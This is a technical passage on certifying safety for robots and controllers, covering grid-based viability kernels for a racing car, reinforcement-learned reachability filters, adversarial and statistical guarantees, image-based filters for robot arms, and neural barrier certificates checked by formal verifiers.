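The car rarely lands exactly on a grid point. The earlier example of a car that brakes at 5 m/s² shows why this matters. Suppose time moves in one-second steps, the driver either brakes fully or coasts, and grid points are 5 m apart in distance and 5 m/s apart in speed. From 40 m and 20 m/s, a second of full braking takes the car to 22.5 m and 15 m/s, halfway between two grid points. Braking from any other grid point where the car is moving also misses the grid, so a procedure that counted only exact hits would remove every moving car from the kernel.

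Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, avoid this by enlarging the dynamics model. They count every grid point within a certain radius of the true successor as a successor, and they make the radius large enough to always include at least one grid point. They prove that the computed kernel converges to the true kernel as the time step and the grid spacing shrink together in a suitable way. The method is usually named for Saint-Pierre, after his *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994).

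Convergence holds only as the grid is refined. On any one grid, the enlargement adds successors that the car cannot reach. In the example, the radius is 2.5 m. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s brakes for one second and ends up 12.5 m from the wall, which can count as 15 m. From there, at 15 m/s, it brakes to 2.5 m from the wall, which can count as 5 m. In the third second, starting at 10 m/s, it ends up 2.5 m beyond the wall, which can count as 0 m, and the same rounding applies in the fourth second. On the grid, the car has stopped safely at the wall. The real car hits the wall at 10 m/s, because it needs 40 m to stop and has only 30 m, and the four roundings added the missing 10 m.

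*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the method as approximating the kernel from outside. The result generally includes points that do not belong to the kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer. For a safeguard, erring in this direction is dangerous because it means treating unsafe states as safe.

### Treating the rounding error as an opponent

The enlarged model picks each rounding error in the car's favour. The correction lets an opponent pick it instead. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, study a game in which Ursule tries to drive a system into a target and Victor tries to keep it out. The discriminating kernel is the largest set in which Victor can answer every move of Ursule's and keep the state in the set. If g is the dynamics model, u is Victor's action and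 w is Ursule's, one pass of the computation is

Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : for every w, some u gives g(x, u, w) in Kₙ }.

Liniger and Lygeros use w to represent the rounding error. The real car is somewhere in the cell around a grid point, at most r away from it. If one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, the Lipschitz constant, then the real car ends the step at most Lr away from where a car starting on the grid point would end. The opponent may choose any error up to that size.

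Victor moves second in this game, which is a fair assumption here because the controller measures where in the cell the car is before choosing an action. The database procedure was stricter because it needed a single action that worked whatever happened next.

With the correction, the algorithm keeps a grid point only if, from every position in its cell, some action leads into the cell of another kept point. The planning model can therefore move from one of these cells to the next forever without rounding errors adding up, so the result approximates the kernel from inside. There are infinitely many possible errors, and checking only a sample could let unsafe points through. For each action, the algorithm therefore computes a box of errors that the action can handle, and it keeps a grid point only if it can confirm that the boxes cover every possible error.

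The same rule applied to distance in the wall example, with any cell that reaches past the wall counted as failed, gives these results:

| Grid spacing | First safe point at 20 m/s, enlarged model | True kernel begins at | First safe point at 20 m/s, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 30 m | 40 m | 55 m |
| 1 m | 38 m | 40 m | 43 m |

The corrected kernel is safe on both grids, but on the coarse one it excludes many cars that could stop in time. Liniger and Lygeros found the same pattern on the track. Their standard kernel kept about the same share of points at every grid spacing, while the corrected one was much smaller on coarse grids and approached the standard one on fine grids.

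### What the correction cost and what it changed

They simulated each planner for 10,000 time steps, which is 200 seconds or about 23 laps.

| Kernel and grid | Mean lap | Steps off the track | Median planning time | Offline computation | Memory for tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms | none | none |
| Standard, coarse | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.90 ms | 5.0 hours | 1.8 GB |
| Standard, fine | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.87 ms | 12.0 hours | 4.4 GB |
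| Corrected, coarse | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.87 ms | 43.5 hours | 1.8 GB |
| Corrected, fine | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.03 ms | 110.5 hours | 4.4 GB |

The correction made the offline computation about nine times longer and the laps 0.02 to 0.03 seconds slower. It did not reduce the number of steps off the track, though the counts are too small to show that it increased them. The proof does not guarantee a reduction, because it covers rounding errors in the four-variable planning model and the simulated car followed the six-variable one. The second controller is also designed to keep the car on the track, which helps explain why the car rarely left it even when the planner used no kernel.

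With the corrected kernel, the car slowed down earlier before bends and left them faster, which Liniger and Lygeros regard as safer driving.

They also put obstacles on the track and recomputed both kernels. In one arrangement the corrected kernel was empty, so its planner had no permitted path, while the planner with the standard kernel avoided every obstacle. In an easier arrangement both planners succeeded, with mean lap times of 9.07 seconds for the standard kernel and 9.27 seconds for the corrected one.

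On the real track, the coarse standard kernel gave a median lap of 8.86 seconds with 42 violations in 200 seconds of driving, and the corrected kernel gave 8.94 seconds with 46. A violation meant coming within 0.5 cm of the edge, and these happened even though the kernel computation left a safety margin by treating the outer 1.5 cm of the track as off limits. Liniger and Lygeros attribute the increase in violations over the simulation mainly to the difference between the real car and the model.

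That difference sometimes put the car outside the kernel, where the table lists no permitted mode. The planner then treated the car as if it were in the nearest viable neighbouring cell. If no neighbouring cell was viable, the car made an emergency stop. This fallback was useful, but no proof covered it, because the planning model does not include stopping.

### How the cost grows with dimension

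A grid with 100 points per axis has 100³ = 10⁶ cells in three dimensions and 100⁶ = 10¹² in six. The racing kernel used roughly one byte per cell. At that size, the table grows from a megabyte to a terabyte. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six.

Liniger and Lygeros planned with a reduced model of four variables because computing the kernel for the six-variable model would have been impractical. A grid of 10¹² points for the six-variable model would have about 15,000 times as many points as their coarse grid. If the time per point stayed the same, the standard kernel would take almost nine years to compute and the corrected one about 76. The reduction also introduced a modelling error that the correction for rounding does not address.

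### Guaranteed bounds at any grid resolution

A state outside the corrected racing kernel may be unsafe, or it may be safe but uncertified. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) separates these cases by computing two bounds on the safety value function in every cell.

Let l be the distance to failure, as before. Its value at the centre of a cell, together with a limit on how fast l can change, gives a lowest and a highest possible value in the cell, l⁻ and l⁺. The method then finds every cell that the system could reach from anywhere in the present cell s under an action a. It repeats two updates until the values stop changing:

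V⁻(s) = min{ l⁻(s), max over a of min over s′ of V⁻(s′) }

V⁺(s) = min{ l⁺(s), max over a of max over s′ of V⁺(s′) }

Here s′ runs over the cells the system could reach. The lower bound V⁻ uses the worst of these cells, and the upper bound V⁺ uses the best. If V⁻ is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If V⁺ is zero or less, every state in the cell leads to failure whatever the controller does, provided the controller has finitely many actions and the computation includes them all. The method splits the remaining, unclassified cells in half and computes again. A coarser grid leaves more cells unclassified, but it never causes a wrong label.

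One test system is a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must stay inside a square while avoiding a round obstacle in the middle. On a grid of 120³ cells, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as unsafe, leaving about 17% unclassified. Tabbara and colleagues then simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each safe cell, and no run violated its bound.

They also tested a harder task, in which the system must reach a target as well as avoid failure:

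| System | State variables | Share of state space classified | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (no controller) | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Point mass steered by acceleration in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Car with variable speed and steering angle | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

The figure for the five-variable car is low because it comes from the eighth round of splitting. The ninth round needed more than the laptop's 18 GB of memory.

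For the constant-speed car, the same task took under 3 seconds on the 120³ grid. ROCS 2.0, an existing tool that also gives guarantees, took 18 seconds at a similar resolution and certified less of the safe region. A standard solver for the continuous-time version took 8,046 seconds and gave no guarantee.

The guarantees of Tabbara and colleagues hold only at the sampled moments, which are 0.3 seconds apart in the car tests. A car could clip the corner of an obstacle between two samples without violating the guarantees. Liniger and Lygeros guard against this in their planning model by rejecting any mode that takes the car off the track during a segment. Tabbara and colleagues also ignore, in their tests, the small errors in the numerical integration that predicts each step. They note that existing solvers can bound these errors and that their method could account for the bounds.

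## Robots that learn which states cannot be recovered from

The computation for the miniature racing car took hours with four state variables. A walking robot has dozens, and a robot arm that works from camera images receives thousands of pixel values at every step, so no grid can cover their states. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates by trial and error, can approximate the safety value function without a grid. The approximation is not proven correct, so researchers test it against adversaries or derive statistical guarantees for it.

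### Learning the value from experience

When time moves in steps, the safety value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

Here l(s) is the margin to failure in state s, and f(s, a) is the next state after the controller takes action a. The system comes closest to failure either now, with margin l(s), or later, on the best course from the next state.

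A grid method solves this equation at every grid point. Reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network Q(s, a) to estimate the value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Training needs only recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a margin and the next state. A simulator or the robot itself can supply these, so training doesn't require a formula for f. A second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest Q, because a robot with infinitely many possible actions cannot compute Q for all of them.

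Applying the equation over and over may not lead to the right answer, because it has wrong solutions too. Suppose the network's output is −100 everywhere and no margin is that low. The right-hand side is then also −100 at every state. The equation holds, training stops, and every state counts as doomed. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

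V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026), a work on humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Discounting makes learning converge because it shrinks errors. If two guesses for V differ by at most e at every state, taking a maximum or a minimum cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γe. Such an update is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states the theorem for Q. The theorem covers exact updates at every state, but a neural network changes its output for many states at once and may settle on something else.

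For a single update, take the car that brakes at 5 m/s², with one-second steps and γ = 0.9. It is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It brakes fully, and a second later it is 17.5 m away at 15 m/s. Early in training, the network's output might be 10 for the first state and 4 for the best action in the second. The update computes a target,

0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × min{35, 4} = 3.5 + 3.6 = 7.1,

and moves the estimate towards it. With a learning rate of 0.5 it moves halfway, from 10 to 8.55.

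Both numbers are far too high, since the car needs 40 m to stop. Negative values first appear at the states past the wall, where l is negative, and spread backwards as training continues. The second state's value eventually settles at −1.65, so the first state's target becomes 3.5 − 1.48, or about 2.0.

That value solves the discounted equation correctly but has the wrong sign, since the true value is 35 − 40 = −5. Discounting always errs upward because each update mixes in some of the present margin, which is never smaller than the smallest margin still to come. With γ = 0.99, the same state gets −4.3, which correctly marks it as unrecoverable, but reducing the initial error to 1% now takes 459 rounds. As γ approaches 1, the bias disappears, but so does the contraction that guarantees the updates converge.

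Training can also go wrong because uniform sampling rarely hits states from which the system barely escapes, which define the edge of the kernel. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, generate such states by finding points where a trajectory just touches the edge of the permitted region without crossing it, then running the dynamics backwards from there. In the braking example, the car just touches the wall if it arrives with speed zero, and running full braking backwards from that point traces out d = v²/(2a), the exact boundary of the kernel. Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a system with eight state variables, for a filter that helps a human driver keep a racing car on an oval track. They report faster learning and fewer failures than with uniform sampling.

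Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the fact that V never exceeds l. He writes V as l minus a non-negative correction and trains the network to produce only the correction. For the car, the correction is the stopping distance. The network's safe set can never include a state inside a detected obstacle, however badly the network learns. It can still include states from which a collision is unavoidable, because a network that always outputs zero would classify the car at 35 m as safe.

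### Training against an adversary

A robot that walks outdoors has to cope with shoves and uneven ground. The learned value should therefore hold for the worst disturbance w within some limit:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }.

In the racing computation, the controller could measure the rounding error before acting. Here the robot must choose each step without knowing the disturbance, because a shove can arrive after it has committed.

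Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, prove that the exact solution of this equation is itself a control barrier function, and that its safe set is the whole robust viability kernel. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy

min over w of Q(s, a, w) ≥ β(V(s)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, a step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. Some action always qualifies, because the safest one keeps the worst-case value at V(s), which is at least β(V(s)). Checking the condition requires only the two value functions, so the filter can protect a robot whose dynamics exist only as a simulator.

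To approximate these functions, Oh and colleagues train three networks together. One estimates Q, one controls the robot to raise Q, and one sets the disturbance to lower it. The disturbance network learns faster than the controller, so that its output stays close to the worst disturbance for the current controller. They then train another disturbance network against controllers saved from many training runs, because the filter may choose actions that the final controller never would. While the robot runs, this network supplies the worst-case w, so the filter doesn't have to search for it at every step.

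The method's first test was on an upright pendulum that fails when it tilts more than 60 degrees. The pendulum has only two state variables, so the true kernel could be computed on a grid for comparison. The learned safe set nearly filled the kernel and was much larger than the safe set of a valid barrier function derived by hand. Every filter in the comparison kept the pendulum safe in all 20 test runs, so the advantage of learning here was greater freedom of movement.

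The harder test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. An adversary could push any point on its body in any direction with up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. A run failed if any corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. Without a filter, the robot failed in 84% of 50 runs. A filter that switched to the learned fallback policy at the last moment reduced this to 62%, and the new filter reduced it to zero.

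The large gap between the two filters comes from errors in the learned value function. Both would be safe if it were exact. When the network overestimates the safety margin, the switching filter acts too late because it waits until the estimated margin is gone. The other filter limits how fast the margin may shrink, so by then it has already started to correct the robot's course. The switching filter also jerked back and forth between the two controllers, which kept the robot from making much progress.

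A perfect score over 50 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6%. More importantly, the adversary in the test was the same disturbance network that the filter used to predict the worst case, so the filter had an accurate forecast of every push. The paper's guarantee for the neural version covers only disturbance policies close to that network, and only if none of them is a stronger attack, so a quite different attack could still succeed.

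### Robustness from keeping options open

Massiani and colleagues obtain a form of robustness without an adversary by using entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards a policy for choosing actions with some randomness. The policy maximises its ordinary reward plus α times its entropy, summed over the future with later steps discounted. The factor α is called the temperature.

In a state with n viable actions, a policy that never leaves the kernel has entropy of at most ln n. In a grid world with four moves, that limit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a cliff, where one move is fatal. A policy rewarded for entropy therefore tends to avoid states with few safe actions, and raising the temperature keeps it further away from them.

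This argument assumes that fatal actions are forbidden, but a learner does not know in advance which actions are fatal. Massiani and colleagues therefore replace the prohibition with a penalty for failure. They prove that, in finite systems without randomness, a large enough penalty makes the policy's probability of taking any action that leaves the kernel as small as one likes. A robot that always takes the policy's most likely action then stays in the kernel.

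The size of the penalty needed depends on how long a doomed system takes to fail. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the fatal action has only 12% of its weight when the action is chosen, so it has to be about eight times larger than an immediate one. The required penalty grows exponentially with this delay unless the designer can penalise doomed states before they fail. It also has to grow with the temperature, or the reward for randomness eventually outweighs it.

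The claim that such policies withstand disturbances rests on experiments. In one, policies were rewarded for leaning a pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle from which its weak motor could not bring it back. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger random errors in the motor commands, although training had included no such errors. A simulated one-legged hopper showed the same trend but moved more slowly, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a robot that stood still. The tests covered only random noise in the actions, which rarely produces the worst sequence of pushes, the one an adversary would look for.

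### From a learned value to a statistical guarantee

Designers often make a learned filter switch to its fallback policy before the estimated value reaches zero, at a threshold they choose by hand. Part of this threshold has to allow for the time between control updates. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computes that part by adding to the unsafe set every state from which the system could enter it within one update period under the worst possible control input.

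The rest of the threshold has to cover the network's errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, measure these with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. They collect states not used in training, simulate the learned safe policy from each one, and compare the value it achieves with the network's estimate. Each state's score is the amount by which the network overestimated this value, or zero if it did not.

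Suppose there are 99 such scores and the designer accepts a 6% chance of error. The method takes the 94th smallest score, say 1.2, and subtracts it from every future estimate. If the next state comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. So with a probability of at least 94%, its score is no larger than 1.2, and the reduced estimate is no higher than the value the safe policy actually achieves. This calculation holds for any network, accurate or not, but an inaccurate one gets a large correction.

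The assumption behind the equal ranks is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration states and the new state would not change their joint probability. Using the correction can break this assumption, because subtracting 1.2 makes the filter switch earlier, which takes the vehicle to different states from those in the calibration set.

Tabbara and colleagues saw signs of this in a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables, in which a car passes a slower one while another approaches. They trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states. Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Using the best network as a filter reduced this to 2%, and using the worst reduced it to 22%. The worst network also had the largest correction, and this extra caution probably made its filter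 less safe, because the filter switched to its safe policy so early that the policy often had to act in situations that were rare in its training.

Combining the five networks protected against a poor one but did not outperform the best one. The ensemble failed in 4% of runs, compared with an average of 8% for its members. It let the ordinary controller continue if any network's reduced estimate was positive, so it relied on the most optimistic of the five. If each bound can fail 6% of the time, at least one of the five may fail up to 30% of the time, so the guarantee for a single network does not carry over to the ensemble.

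A second stage therefore tests the finished filter as a whole by running N new trajectories and counting the k that end in failure. The probability that the next run is safe then follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The ensemble failed in 2 of 50 runs, which would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12%. With the same proportion of failures in 1,000 runs, or 40 failures, the bound would fall to about 5%.

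This guarantee holds only if the starting states are drawn independently from the same distribution as those in deployment, so it doesn't cover a new kind of road. Even on familiar roads, it holds only on average. The runs that fail may all begin in the same kind of dangerous situation, where the filter might fail nearly every time. A barrier certificate, by contrast, covers every permitted starting state, including one that an adversary picks.

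### Failures that only a camera can see

Robot arms in homes and workshops can fail in ways that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a drink, toppling a stack or putting something heavy on something fragile. A spill is irreversible in the everyday sense, and it may become unavoidable well before any liquid leaves the glass. A filter therefore has to use images to recognise states where failure can no longer be avoided.

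*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) moves the reachability computation into a latent space for this purpose. A neural network compresses what the robot observes into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and a learned world model predicts the latent state that will follow an action. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with the latent state z replacing s, the world model replacing f, and a failure function of z replacing the margin l. Such filters still handle only the failures they were trained to handle, and people usually choose the switching threshold by judgement.

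In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user specify the failure in words. A pretrained vision-language model combines an instruction, such as "avoid the milk box", with the camera images to form the filter's latent state. The same scene can therefore have a high value under one instruction and a low value under another. In simulation, a robot arm had to move a block or wipe a surface without touching the named objects.

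In *CrossSafe* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai share one filter among five different two-armed robots. The same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's, so the latent state also describes the position and motion of every link of the arms. They trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on those four and on the fifth, all in simulation with a drink carton as the obstacle.

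| Filter and test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language filter, moving a block, exact object positions | 76% | 46% | 100% | 60% |
| Language filter, moving a block, camera images | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Language filter, wiping, exact object positions | 84% | 48% | 62% | 9% |
| Language filter, wiping, camera images | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |
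| Shared filter, robots seen in training | 64% | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Shared filter, robot not seen in training | 64% | 50% | 32% | 29% |

(For wiping, task success is the share of the dirt removed.)

These filters reduce collisions, but they are not reliable enough to be trusted to prevent an irreversible one. Poor vision is only part of the reason, since in the block task the arm collided just as often when the language filter received the objects' exact positions. Naming an object in the instruction did reduce contact with it. When the controller steered the arm at an object, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the instruction named it and in 74% if it did not. Naming made little difference for objects that were new to the filter, where the rates were 52% and 60%.

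The shared filter lowered collisions for four of the five new robots but raised them for the Piper, from 52% to 56%. Training used a discount factor of 0.9 with 25 control steps per second, which gives a margin one second ahead a weight of only 7%. Running the whole filter took 73 milliseconds, almost twice the length of a control step, which is too slow for a moving arm, although a simulator can pause for the result.

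Failures are also hard to label. Both of these filters learned from distances that the simulator measured, which works for collisions but not for "do not spill". Tabbara and colleagues therefore showed eleven vision-language models 250 images in which the arm had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures, and GPT-5.5 recognised 53%. Two models recognised none. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86% but also flagged 64% of the harmless images as failures. A filter trained on labels that miss half of all spills would learn a failure set that omits many of them, and its value function would be wrong even if everything else worked.

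### What is lost when the dynamics model is learned

The two 2026 manipulation filters learned from a physics simulator, which followed consistent laws and could measure distances exactly. When a world model replaces the simulator, the value function describes what can happen in the model, which may predict a way out of a state that has none in reality.

The racing computation could treat its rounding error as an opponent because the grid spacing limited the size of that error. A learned model has no such known limit, and its errors build up over time. If each prediction adds at most 1 mm of error and each step can stretch the existing error by 10%, the prediction may be off by almost 6 cm after 20 steps, more than enough to miss the edge of a table. The 1 mm is itself only measured on past data and may not hold for movements missing from that data.

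The search for a safe action makes such errors more dangerous. In a doomed state every action leads to failure, but the equation takes the maximum over all actions, so one falsely good prediction makes the state look safe. If there are ten actions and each independently has a 10% chance of such an error, the state looks safe 65% of the time.

The latent state can also leave out something that matters. If the camera image doesn't show whether a jar's lid is screwed on, both cases may produce the same z, even though tipping the jar causes a spill only when the lid is loose. No function of z can then give the right value for both cases. In a block-stacking test of the language filter, the safe policy sometimes moved the arm out of the camera's view, so the filter lacked the information it needed to evaluate the next action.

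Even proof methods for neural networks would not close this gap, because a proof about a world model does not rule out differences between the model and the real world. Trials on the real robot can reveal these errors, but they may cause more spills, in addition to those recorded to teach the model what a spill looks like. A stricter safety standard also requires many more trials. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 ends in a spill takes 59 runs without a spill, and for one in 1,000 it takes 2,995.

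## Neural-network barriers checked by proof

The robots' learned value functions had no proof behind them. But a trained neural network is an exact formula, so a verifier, a program that reasons about such formulas, can prove statements about the network's output for infinitely many inputs at once. Engineers can train a network as a barrier and check the barrier inequalities at every state, not just a sample. The check requires a dynamics model written as equations, and it slows down sharply as networks and state spaces grow.

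### A spacecraft that must approach slowly

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, proved a barrier for a simulated spacecraft that docks with another one. The state is the craft's position (x, y) relative to its target, in metres, and its velocity. At each time step a neural network reads the state and sets two forces, F₁ and F₂, of up to 1 newton each. The craft has a mass of 12 kg, and the dynamics model is a standard approximation for two objects in neighbouring orbits:

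ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + F₁/12 and ÿ = −2nẋ + F₂/12,

where n = 0.001027 radians per second describes the orbit.

The main part of the failure set comes from a published benchmark. The craft fails if its speed exceeds 0.2 + 2nr metres per second, where r is its distance from the target. At 10 m the limit is about 0.22 m/s. Mandal and colleagues added positions too far from the target to the failure set, so that the proof has to cover only a bounded area. The craft must also reach a square 0.7 m wide around the target.

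A competent pilot could easily keep to this limit, because full thrust slows the craft nearly 200 times faster than the limit tightens during the approach. Almost every state within the limit therefore belongs to the viability kernel. The learned controller still needs a proof that it obeys the limit. Mandal and colleagues first trained networks of several sizes without a certificate and simulated each one 4,000 times. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 kept to it in every run. Even 4,000 runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of about one in 1,300.

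### A certificate for safety and arrival

The certificate is a second network, V, which assigns a number to each state. If x′ is the state that follows x under the learned controller, V has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 1 at every state where the craft may start;
- V(x) ≥ 1.00001 at every state in the failure set;
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ 0.0000001 at every state outside the target square where V(x) ≤ 1.

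V falls at every step until the craft arrives, so V − 1 is a barrier certificate for a system that moves in steps. The third condition also proves that the craft arrives, because V has a lowest value and cannot fall forever. However, it sets only a loose limit on how long arrival takes. If V never dropped below −10, for example, the limit would be 110 million steps, whereas most of the simulated networks docked in 50 to 60. The required drop is also about the size of single-precision rounding error near 1, so the proof relies on the verifier calculating more accurately than that.

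The conditions involve only one step, whereas a direct proof of docking would have to reason about a chain of at least 50 copies of the controller. Mandal and colleagues also tried dividing the state space into cells and recording which cells can lead to which, much as the racing-car computation did. Near zero velocity the recorded transitions formed loops, so this method could not prove arrival even for a controller that always docks.

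### Why a training loss of zero proves nothing

Training minimises a loss that measures how badly V violates the conditions at sampled states. Apart from small margins, the loss is the average of max(0, V(x) − 1) over the sampled starting states plus ten times the average of max(0, V(x′) − V(x)) over the sampled states with V(x) ≤ 1. A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at every sample, but they may still fail between samples.

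Suppose a system has four state variables, and a barrier condition fails in a region that spans a tenth of each variable's range. That region fills one ten-thousandth of the state space, so 5,000 random samples have a 61% chance of missing it. A single such region can invalidate the guarantee, because the system may pass through it on the way to failure.

The car that brakes at 5 m/s² shows how this happens. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and such networks compute functions made of flat pieces. So let the barrier be h = d − L(v), where L is an estimate of the stopping distance made of two straight pieces. Up to 10 m/s, L rises by 2 m for each extra m/s of speed. Above that, it rises by s metres, and training has to find s. Under full braking, h changes at the rate

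ḣ = 5 × (slope of L) − v.

On the boundary h = 0, this rate must not be negative, so a valid barrier for speeds up to 20 m/s needs s to be at least 4. If the training samples have speeds of 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 m/s, training may stop at s = 3.8 with zero loss. But with this s, h falls at 0.5 m/s when the speed is 19.5 m/s, even under full braking.

The usual remedy is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a loop of training and checking:

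1. Train the network on the sampled states until the loss is zero.
2. Ask the verifier for any state that violates a condition.
3. If it returns one, add that state and some of its neighbours to the samples and train again.
4. If it proves that no such state exists, stop. The network is now a valid certificate.

For the car, the verifier might return 19.5 m/s as a counterexample. If that speed is added to the samples, training could stop at s = 3.9, which still fails at 19.8 m/s. If the loss also requires a margin of 0.5 m/s at every sample, training has to raise s to 4, and the next check succeeds. Mandal and colleagues use both margins and neighbouring samples for this reason.

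A counterexample can be a safe state. With s = 3.8, the claimed safe set at 20 m/s begins 58 m from the wall, although the car needs only 40 m to stop. With s = 4, it begins at 60 m. Using four equal pieces instead of two would reduce that distance to 50 m, and using twenty would reduce it to 42 m. Larger networks can therefore certify more of the viability kernel, but they are harder to verify.

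### What the verifier could handle

Marabou, the verifier that Mandal and colleagues used, relies on each ReLU neuron being either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any state violates a condition. The spacecraft suits this method because its next state depends linearly on its present state and the forces on it.

The number of patterns makes the conditions hard to check. The controller has 40 hidden neurons and the certificate has 60. The third condition uses the controller once and the certificate twice, so it involves 160 neurons and up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) patterns. Marabou can rule out many patterns at a time, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

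Mandal and colleagues therefore designed the controller to make the proof easier. They cut each hidden layer from the benchmark's 256 neurons to 20, replaced the smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and started initial training 5 m from the target instead of 150 m. They also replaced the curved speed limit with straight pieces that enclose the entire original failure set, so the approximation is conservative.

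Fixing some of V's values in advance made the task easier. V is 1.2 throughout the failure set and −10 in the target square by definition, so the second condition holds automatically and the network only has to learn the rest. Each method had five attempts of up to 12 hours for each starting area, with the craft at rest:

| Starting area, metres from the target on each axis | Plain certificate | Some values fixed | Chain of certificates |
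|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| up to 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| up to 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| up to 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| up to 11 | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

The loss on the samples was zero before every check, but the verifier usually found a counterexample elsewhere. For the 2 m area, the successful runs with fixed values took 3 to 10 rounds, so each produced at least two networks that failed the check despite having zero loss.

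The chain in the last column divides the journey among several controllers. The first has a certificate for starting positions up to 3 m away. The second handles starting positions up to 5 m away and only has to reach the states that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. Three more stages extend the distance to 7, 9 and 11 m. The fastest run for the full chain took 5.7 hours and the average was 7.7 hours. Both figures count only the fastest of the five attempts at each earlier stage, so the whole computation took considerably longer.

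The proof covers every starting position in the area, for a craft that starts at rest and follows the orbital equations exactly, with perfect sensors and no disturbances. It covers only the moments when the controller sets its forces, not the intervals between them, when those forces stay constant.

### Covering a region with straight lines

Checking on-off patterns does not work for smooth neurons, because they have none. Linear bound propagation handles both smooth and on-off neurons by enclosing each neuron's output between two straight lines.

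Suppose a tiny network computes B(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 1, and the task is to prove that B is positive for every x from −1 to 3. ReLU(x) is never negative, so B(x) ≥ 1 − x/2. This lower bound falls to −0.5 at x = 3, so it doesn't prove the claim, although B itself is 2.5 there. Splitting the range at x = 1 completes the proof. On the left half, the lower bound is at least 0.5. On the right half, the neuron is always on, so B(x) = x/2 + 1, which is at least 1.5.

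In a deeper network, the program passes the lines from layer to layer until the output lies between two linear functions of the state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended this to control barrier functions. That is harder because the inequality involves the slope of B multiplied by the dynamics, and the slope is itself a product of terms from different layers. If p and q have lower limits p₋ and q₋, then (p − p₋)(q − q₋) cannot be negative, which gives

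pq ≥ p₋q + q₋p − p₋q₋.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so it can replace the product. For curved dynamics, the method uses a tangent and a proven bound on the tangent's error.

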